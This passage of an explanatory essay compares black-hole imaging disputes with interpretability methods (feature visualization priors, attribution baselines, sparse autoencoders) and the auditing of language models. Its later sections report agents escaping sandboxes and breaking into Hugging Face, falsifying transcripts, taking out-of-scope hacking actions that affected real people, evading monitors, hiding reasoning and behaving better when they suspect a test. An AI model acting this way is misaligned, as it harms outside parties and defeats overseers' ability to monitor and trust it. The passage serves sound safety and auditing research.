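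In most images made from a second day's data, the ring was still there but fainter, and a diagonal streak ran across it. The collaboration traced the streak to large swings in the signal between Chile and Mexico, and the ring became clearer when it removed those measurements. This explanation is plausible, but a ring sharpened by removing data after an image looks wrong is weaker evidence than one that appears without that step. The Bayesian program also produced a clear ring from both days combined, without removing those measurements.

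Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A\*, from the Data*, argue that the ring is an artifact of the array's gaps, which create ripples around a point of light. In these observations, the first strong ripple is 49.09 microarcseconds from the central peak and about half as high. The EHT had estimated the diameter of the black hole's shadow as 48.7 ± 7 microarcseconds. An imaging method that didn't fully remove the ripples could turn them into a ring of about this size. Miyoshi and colleagues obtained rings from simulated data that contained only noise or a single point.

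Their own image of Sagittarius A* is elongated from east to west and brighter in the east, which agrees with earlier observations at longer wavelengths. They consider it more reliable than the ring image because its amplitude errors were half as large, but the two images had comparable errors in the closure quantities.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A\** objects that Miyoshi and colleagues ignored the source's variability and presented one image instead of the full range that fits the data. It also criticizes them for self-calibrating the real data with a point as the trial image, which favors a compact image, but the simulated data with a ring. If the second criticism is right, their test resembles Einstein from noise. The test shows that self-calibration can create a ring, but it is evidence against the EHT's image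 only if the EHT's methods did the same, and some of those methods don't calibrate to any particular shape. Miyoshi and colleagues infer that the public data had already been through a step equivalent to calibration to a point.

The amplitude errors don't show which side is right, because self-calibration can reduce them for a wrong image too. Closure quantities are a fairer test, but in 2024 they favored neither side. The match in size between the ring and the ripples suggests an artifact, but Miyoshi and colleagues accept that relativity predicts a shadow of the same size. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022) had already made a similar argument about M87*. That argument now looks weak, because the 2018 observations had different gaps and gave almost the same diameter.

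The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration also cites the fact that only 2% of its images of Sagittarius A* had no ring as strong evidence of a ring. But it warns in its imaging paper that such percentages don't measure likelihood. The test with the invented point source is better evidence, because it shows that the same programs rarely produce a ring where there is none.

In *A Probable Image of the Black-Hole Shadow in Sgr A\**, Miyoshi, Kato and colleagues (2026) present a new image, chosen from up to a billion candidates because its closure phases fit the data best. It fits clearly better than both the EHT's ring and their own 2024 image. They interpret it as a shadow with a disk seen nearly edge-on, and they also made a movie to account for the variability. This answers some of the earlier criticism. But with so many candidates, the best one may owe part of its advantage to fitting the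 noise, as the most probable images of M87* did. Showing all the candidates that fit nearly as well would reveal how much of the new shape the data require.

*Measuring the Black Hole and Accretion Parameters of Sagittarius A\** (2026) takes the ring as its starting point and fits a model of the black hole and its surrounding gas to the EHT data. According to the paper, earlier fits measured the ring's diameter and width well, but its asymmetry depended on the method. The ring around Sagittarius A* is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the one around M87*, and nobody can yet say where the ring is brightest.

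### One unit under several priors

Interpretability researchers can survey a feature visualization in the same way. The table shows the best picture of the earlier unit, x₁ + 0.9·x₂, under four priors. All the pictures have Euclidean norm 1, so their activations are comparable.

| Prior | Picture | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Small Euclidean norm | (0.74, 0.67) | 1.35 |
| Small sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
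| Equal neighboring pixels | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.34 |
| Fixed amounts of coarse and fine detail | (0.83, 0.55) | 1.33 |

The first pixel is bright in all four pictures. The second pixel affects the unit almost as much, but the comparison excludes it because it isn't bright in one sparse picture. A filter can help, as it did for M87*. If the researcher discards any picture whose activation is less than 90% of the highest, the sparse picture is removed, and both pixels are bright in the other three.

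But the filter assumes a particular way of scaling the pictures. If the researcher instead scales each picture so that its absolute values add up to 1, the sparse picture has the highest activation, 1.00, and the others reach 0.95 or 0.96, so all four pass. A high activation alone can't show which prior is right, so the researcher also needs to test the priors on units whose correct pictures are known.

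The last row is a two-pixel version of MACO, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. MACO fixes the strengths, or magnitudes, of an image's Fourier components at their average over a large set of photographs and searches only for their phases. Two pixels have only two Fourier components, their sum and their difference. If these have magnitudes 10 and 2, the search can choose only their signs, which leaves (6, 4), (4, 6) and the negatives of both. Of these, (6, 4) is best for this unit.

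Fel and colleagues developed MACO because Olah and colleagues' 2017 recipe fails on many newer networks. They found that the pictures the recipe produced for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do, and random transformations did not solve the problem. MACO needs only two kinds of transformation, random cropping and added noise, and has no regularizer weight to adjust.

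The comparison used 500 pictures of output units for each network. The first score measured the distance, in the network's intermediate layers, between each picture and photographs of the same class. The second, FID, compared the pictures as a group with photographs. The third was the share of pictures that a different classifier assigned to the intended class. The table gives the results for one vision transformer, with VGG16 as the classifier for the third score.

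| Score | Better when | MACO | 2017 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs | Lower | 1,097 | 1,817 |
| FID | Lower | 242 | 258 |
| Recognized by VGG16 | Higher | 50% | 30% |

All three scores are higher for pictures that look like ordinary examples of the class. MACO has an advantage on the first two because it takes its magnitudes from photographs. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of the comparison for a similar reason. If a network relied on a shortcut that other networks ignore, an accurate picture of that shortcut would get a low score on the third measure.

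MACO removes the adjustable weight, but the fixed magnitudes are still a prior. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂, so it responds only to the contrast between the two pixels. Its best picture under a limit on the Euclidean norm is (0.71, −0.71), but MACO can give (6, 4), which is mostly uniform brightness with a little contrast. MACO also fades out regions where the gradient stayed small during the search, which can hide irrelevant background. The fading would not help in this example, because both pixels have gradients of the same size.

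*VITAL*, the 2025 method mentioned earlier, takes its prior from the network under study. It guides the search with statistics of the network's internal features for real images and a measure of which features are relevant to the unit. This addresses the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that visualizations and photographs activate different units in the earlier layers. But a search that aims for photograph-like activations will do better on a check for that difference, so passing the check is weaker evidence. The user study of *VITAL* is more informative because the search did not use people's answers.

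MACO and *VITAL* are useful additions to a survey because their assumptions differ from those of the 2017 recipe. If a curve appears with all three, it probably doesn't depend on MACO's fixed magnitudes or on *VITAL*'s statistics of internal features.

### The baseline of an attribution map

For many attribution maps, the most important choice is the baseline, an image that stands for the absence of information. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of pixel i is

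(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i)

The attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. The unit x₁ + 0.9·x₂ has the same gradient everywhere, so the effect of the baseline is easy to see for the input (0, 10).

| Baseline | Attributions | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (0, 9) | From 0 to 9 |
| Gray (5, 5) | (−5, 4.5) | From 9.5 to 9 |
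| White (10, 10) | (−10, 0) | From 19 to 9 |

The method can never mark a pixel that matches the baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, a black baseline would leave the dog out of the explanation and a white baseline would leave out the snow, regardless of the network.

Unlike the images of M87*, these maps can all be correct, because each one explains a different change in the output. No further measurement would show that one of them is the true map. A researcher who has a particular comparison in mind, such as a scan with a lesion and the same scan without it, should use the scan without the lesion as the baseline. Otherwise, it makes sense to try several baselines and see which conclusions they share. Here, the second pixel has the higher signed attribution with every baseline. But if the heat map shows only absolute values, the second pixel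 looks more important with the black baseline and the first with the other two.

Averaging the maps would hide this disagreement. The average of the black and white results is (−5, 4.5), the same as the map for gray. A reader who saw only the average could not tell that the two maps marked different pixels.

### Sparse autoencoders with different assumptions

Two obvious settings to vary in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are the level of sparsity and the type of encoder. Hindupur and colleagues found that the type of encoder can hide some concepts. Suppose three concepts lie on a line, at activations of 1, 2 and 3. A standard SAE feature has a flat boundary, so it can pick out the first concept by splitting the line at 1.5 or the third by splitting it at 2.5, but no single feature can pick out the second. Someone who trained only standard SAEs might conclude that the network doesn't represent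 the second concept separately, however many seeds they tried.

Hindupur and colleagues designed another type of SAE, SpaDE, whose features depend on distance, so a single feature can cover the middle of the line. A concept that appears only in SpaDE isn't necessarily an artifact, because the other types may be unable to represent it. Requiring a feature to appear in every type is therefore a good way to avoid false features, but it doesn't reliably show that a concept is absent.

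Chanin and colleagues showed in 2025 that an SAE can also learn mixtures of the true features if its sparsity is too high or too low. If too few features are active at once, the SAE combines features that often occur together. If too many are active, it can find other mixtures that reconstruct the activations just as well.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose the true feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) are equally common. On average, 4/3 true features are then active. The table compares the true directions with two wrong dictionaries and gives the average squared error of the best reconstruction with nonnegative feature values.

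| Directions | One active feature | 4/3 on average | Two active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the true features | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0 |

When only one feature may be active, the dictionary with the diagonal is more accurate than the true one because it can reconstruct (3, 3) with a single feature. When two may be active, the third dictionary is as accurate as the true one, although both of its directions are mixtures. The true dictionary is more accurate than the alternatives only at the correct sparsity level.

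At the wrong sparsity, filtering SAEs by reconstruction error can therefore favor the wrong features. Chanin and colleagues propose a measure to help find the right sparsity. It worked on artificial data with known features, and in language models it gave about the same sparsity at which single features best detected known concepts. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs are too sparse, though there is no direct way to confirm this in real networks.

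A survey of three SAE types at four levels of sparsity would require 12 SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours for each of theirs. At that rate, the survey would take 144 hours of computing for one layer, before any repeats with new seeds. The researcher could then match features across the SAEs and report which types and sparsity levels each one appears in. A feature that appears only in the sparsest SAEs may be a merger of two others, which the researcher can check by looking for inputs where only one of the two is active.

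### A proposed report for one unit

A survey of one feature visualization would take much less work. The survey below is a proposal, not an established procedure, and all its results are invented.

The researcher chooses a channel in the middle of an image classifier and tests every combination of four weights for total variation, three strengths of random transformation, and three ways of representing the image (pixels, Fourier components, and MACO's fixed magnitudes). Each of the 36 combinations is run from five different noise patterns, which produces 180 pictures.

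The first filter requires all five pictures from a combination to activate the channel more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Suppose 28 combinations pass. The second filter applies the same settings to four units already known to detect particular shapes, such as round spots, squares or curves. To pass, a combination must produce pictures in which people who haven't been told the shapes can recognize them. Suppose 11 combinations pass both filters, which leaves 55 pictures of the channel.

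Other people then list what they see in each of the 55 pictures, without knowing which channel or settings produced it. They do the same for pictures of four more units, made with the same 11 combinations. The researcher already knows what these units respond to and did not use them to choose the settings. Their pictures show how often the method adds something that isn't there, as the invented point source did in the survey of Sagittarius A*. In this example, none of the four units responds to any of the elements in the table.

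| Element | Pictures of the channel | Pictures of the four other units |
|---|---|---|
| Fur texture | 55 of 55 | 3 of 220 |
| Downward curves | 38 of 55 | 20 of 220 |
| Eyes | 21 of 55 | 84 of 220 |

Fur is the only element in every kept picture, and the method rarely adds it to pictures of other units. The curves are less certain, because whether they appear depends on the settings or the starting noise. They deserve a closer look, though, because they appear in 69% of the channel's pictures and only 9% of the other units' pictures. Eyes appear in 38% of both, so these pictures provide no evidence that the channel detects eyes.

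Along with the table, the researcher would publish the whole grid, the filters, the number of combinations that passed each filter, and all 55 pictures. The percentages are not probabilities, for the same reason as in the EHT's surveys. The researcher would next add or remove fur in ordinary photographs and measure how the channel responds, so the survey is only needed to choose what to test.

The main weakness of this method is that it can't test an assumption that all the kept settings share. Suppose the channel also responds to stripes one pixel wide, and the network uses them. Only settings with a weak total variation penalty and weak transformations could show the stripes. But these settings also produce a lot of fine noise, which could make the spots, squares and curves hard to recognize, so they may fail the second filter. If they do, all 55 pictures will lack stripes, and their agreement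 won't be evidence that the channel ignores them.

The test cases can include a unit known to detect fine stripes, which would do more to reveal the problem than adding regularizers of the same kind. The invented jets served this purpose in the tests for M87*. If no combination can recover both the stripes and the larger shapes, the researcher can keep separate settings for fine patterns, or state that the survey could not have detected them.

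## How auditing a network differs from imaging an object

A researcher can remove part of a network and run it again within minutes to see how the output changes, which an astronomer can't do with the ring of a black hole. But auditing has two difficulties that imaging doesn't. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network, and a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

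### Reading and changing every part

The EHT never measured most of M87*'s Fourier transform, but a researcher who has a network's files can read every weight and, for any input, every activation, without measurement noise. Many checks also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of null network need no retraining and take no more compute than one run of the network, and that resampling can reuse stored activations.

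The biggest advantage of auditing a network is that the researcher can change one part and see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

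The model might have represented the wrong answer as true in this context, or represented the correct answer but not used it. Goel and colleagues traced the problem to the model's attention heads. An attention head scores each earlier position in the text using a "key" from that position and a "query" from the current one, and takes more information from higher-scoring positions. Features for harm in the key and features for refusal in the query combined to lower the correct answer's score.

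Invented numbers can illustrate what this explanation predicts. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the correct answer gets 88% of the attention the two share. If harm and refusal together subtract 4 from the correct answer's score, its share falls to 12%. Setting the refusal feature to zero should then restore the share to 88%, even though the harmful statement is still in the prompt. If the model had instead come to represent the wrong answer as true, there would be no obvious reason for this to help.

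In the real model, suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 correct answers instead of 62. This is good evidence for the explanation, because merely damaging the network would probably have left accuracy near 50%. But it doesn't prove that the feature caused the whole drop. Goel and colleagues used negative steering, which can push a feature below zero rather than just remove it. In the example, pushing the feature to minus half its original strength would add 2 to the correct answer's score and give it 98% of the attention. Setting the feature to exactly zero, and suppressing unrelated features by the same amount, would help separate these effects. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

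Auditors don't always have this kind of access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and could not run the main model involved. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's, and attributes this partly to how new interpretability tools are, since most struggle with long tasks carried out by large models.

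Full access to a model also doesn't guarantee honest pictures, because whoever controls a model can alter its visualizations without changing its ordinary behavior.

### Several explanations for one network

A black hole has one true image at any moment, even if the data can't determine it. A network also has one set of weights, and the auditor can read them, but a list of billions of numbers isn't a usable explanation for a person. Researchers look for something simpler, such as a circuit or a set of features, and more than one may fit.

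This problem is called non-identifiability. Besides it and the estimation error described earlier, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names two more ways an explanation can go wrong. The two-pixel instrument can illustrate all four.

| Failure | Two pixels | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Noise changes the reading from 10 to 10.4 | A circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts |
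| Misspecification | The analyst allows only equal pixels, but a second reading shows a difference of 6 | The method allows only straight directions, but the network arranges weekdays in a circle |
| Non-identifiability | (8, 2) and (5, 5) both give the reading of 10 | Two different circuits reproduce the same outputs |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The analyst measures the total and reports which pixel is brighter | A probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network computes it |

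More data reduces estimation error but doesn't solve the other three problems. Misspecification makes even the best explanation of the allowed kind fit badly, a warning sign that non-identifiability doesn't produce.

The paper describes two causes of non-identifiability. The first is underspecification, where the evidence constrains the explanation too little. This mainly affects probes, attribution maps and SAEs, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network can each produce the behavior alone. This mainly affects methods that remove or change parts of the network, and the remedy is to run more varied experiments.

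The paper gives a small example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A standard way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes this test, and so does the one containing only B. The table shows what each circuit predicts, including for two experiments that force a node to 1.

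| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns can't distinguish the three explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable. Only forcing the nodes to 1 shows that the network uses both.

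Removing one node at a time would be even more misleading. The output stays correct when either A or B is removed alone, so an auditor might conclude that neither matters. In this network, the auditor can find the mistake by removing both, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test, and some behaviors may have three or more paths. According to the paper, backup paths in large networks may also work only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which experiments will reveal them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cite self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed one, as a reason interventions don't give clean information.

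Realists about explanation hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. The example partly supports them, because the right experiments reveal two parallel paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist also needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, though it doesn't reject realism.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives realists more reason for optimism. He argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural parts, and that many neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts because of flaws in early networks and weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1 were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this holds widely, researchers could study neurons directly and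 avoid some of the assumptions that come with an SAE. It would not solve the problem of backup paths, because the standard test still can't show which explanation is right even though nodes A and B are easy to interpret.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, have given up near-complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They prefer tasks with measurable results, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. "A only" and "B only" are equally useful for predicting ordinary outputs, so a pragmatist needn't choose between them.

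This is a reasonable position as long as the test matches the intended use. Suppose an output of 1 is a harmful behavior, and a developer removes A because an audit identified it as the cause. The behavior will continue through B, even though the explanation predicted every ordinary output correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but warns that a test of usefulness without null controls or estimates of uncertainty can still give false results. It recommends reporting every explanation that remains. An auditor who has run only the standard test should therefore report that either path is sufficient, without naming one as the cause.

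### Models that suspect a test

The light from M87* left the galaxy long before anyone built a telescope, so observing the light could not have changed what the galaxy emitted. Language models, however, often detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

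Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in activation space associated with evaluation awareness, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues warn that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether the intervention revealed behavior the model had been hiding or caused it as a side effect. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same length. If these also raised the rate to 8%, the result would provide little evidence about evaluation awareness.

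Running more tests doesn't correct for this kind of error. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves at a rate r in the others. The auditor will measure a rate of

(1 − a) · r

If r is 8% and a is 96%, the measured rate is 0.32%. Running a hundred times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of 0.32%. To learn r, the auditor has to make the tests harder to recognize, reduce the model's awareness, or find out how much awareness changes its behavior.

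A simple way to study the last question is to tell the model it is being tested. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%.

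The difference for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line might also reduce cheating by reminding the model of the rules, even if the model does not behave well specifically to pass tests. A line that stressed good behavior without mentioning a benchmark would be a useful comparison.

Evaluation awareness can also make behavior worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replications of the test in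 which the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a model would behave better or worse outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model could also behave badly after its release if it wrongly concludes that real people are simulated.

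Evaluation awareness has become more common. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how far the test results were wrong. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

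Auditors could compensate by watching models during real use, which companies commonly do by having one language model read another's actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

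凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The summary also reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the most weakly protected of several simulated sandboxes without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor in this test had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, but still detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

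### Internal evidence in recent audits

If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, its activations may contain evidence that is missing from its text. Developers have begun to use this evidence in pre-release audits. The intervention on Sonnet 4.5 was an early example, and it didn't need a detailed explanation of the network. Nanda and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts.

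In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a newer method that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Some descriptions in the audit indicated that Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test, although it had not said so.

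The rebuilt vector provides a check like an astronomer's residual, but a description can still contain errors. The writer starts as a language model, so it can produce fluent text about almost anything. A false detail may remain if it doesn't make the rebuilt vector worse. Because the two copies learn together, they could also come to use a phrase in a way a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

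They checked their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Changing a prompt is particularly useful because it tests the model's behavior without relying on another reading of its activations. They also tested the method on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents given the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This removes one of the doubts about the 2025 auditing game, where the SAE was trained on the documents used to plant the hidden objective.

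Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, uses internal evidence on a larger scale. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

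The comparison with earlier models is a helpful safeguard because it gives some idea of what is normal. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The audit underestimated the risk if awareness made the model more honest in most of the 43%, but could have overestimated it if awareness made the model more reckless, as it may have done in AISI's hacking test. Reducing awareness by intervention, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, and repeating the same conversations would help measure the effect.

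The judge's scores also need controls. An auditor could include some conversations in which the model is told it is being tested and others in which nothing suggests a test. High scores in the second group would need investigation, because they could be errors by the judge or correct readings of a model that mistakes an ordinary conversation for a test.

Tools for reading a network's internals involve choices, just as imaging programs do. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a network's middle layers. It measures how changes in the activations affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words at the end. In their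 tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The filtering may also make the readings look cleaner than the evidence justifies, so a good null control would run the whole procedure, including the filters, on a network with random weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their code, so others can try this.

Anthropic's interpretability team previously aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards practical research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, while continuing some basic research on how models reason and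 generalize.

Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the change. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing number of incidents, including the one at AISI. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability.

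Investigating an incident is harder in one respect than doing a routine audit, because the investigators already know what happened and may favor readings that fit their explanation. But they can replay the incident many times with small changes if the model and the records still exist. AISI did this for the hacking test and published its results alongside Anthropic's, so readers could compare two separate investigations. For the break-in at Hugging Face, METR could not replay anything on the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either.
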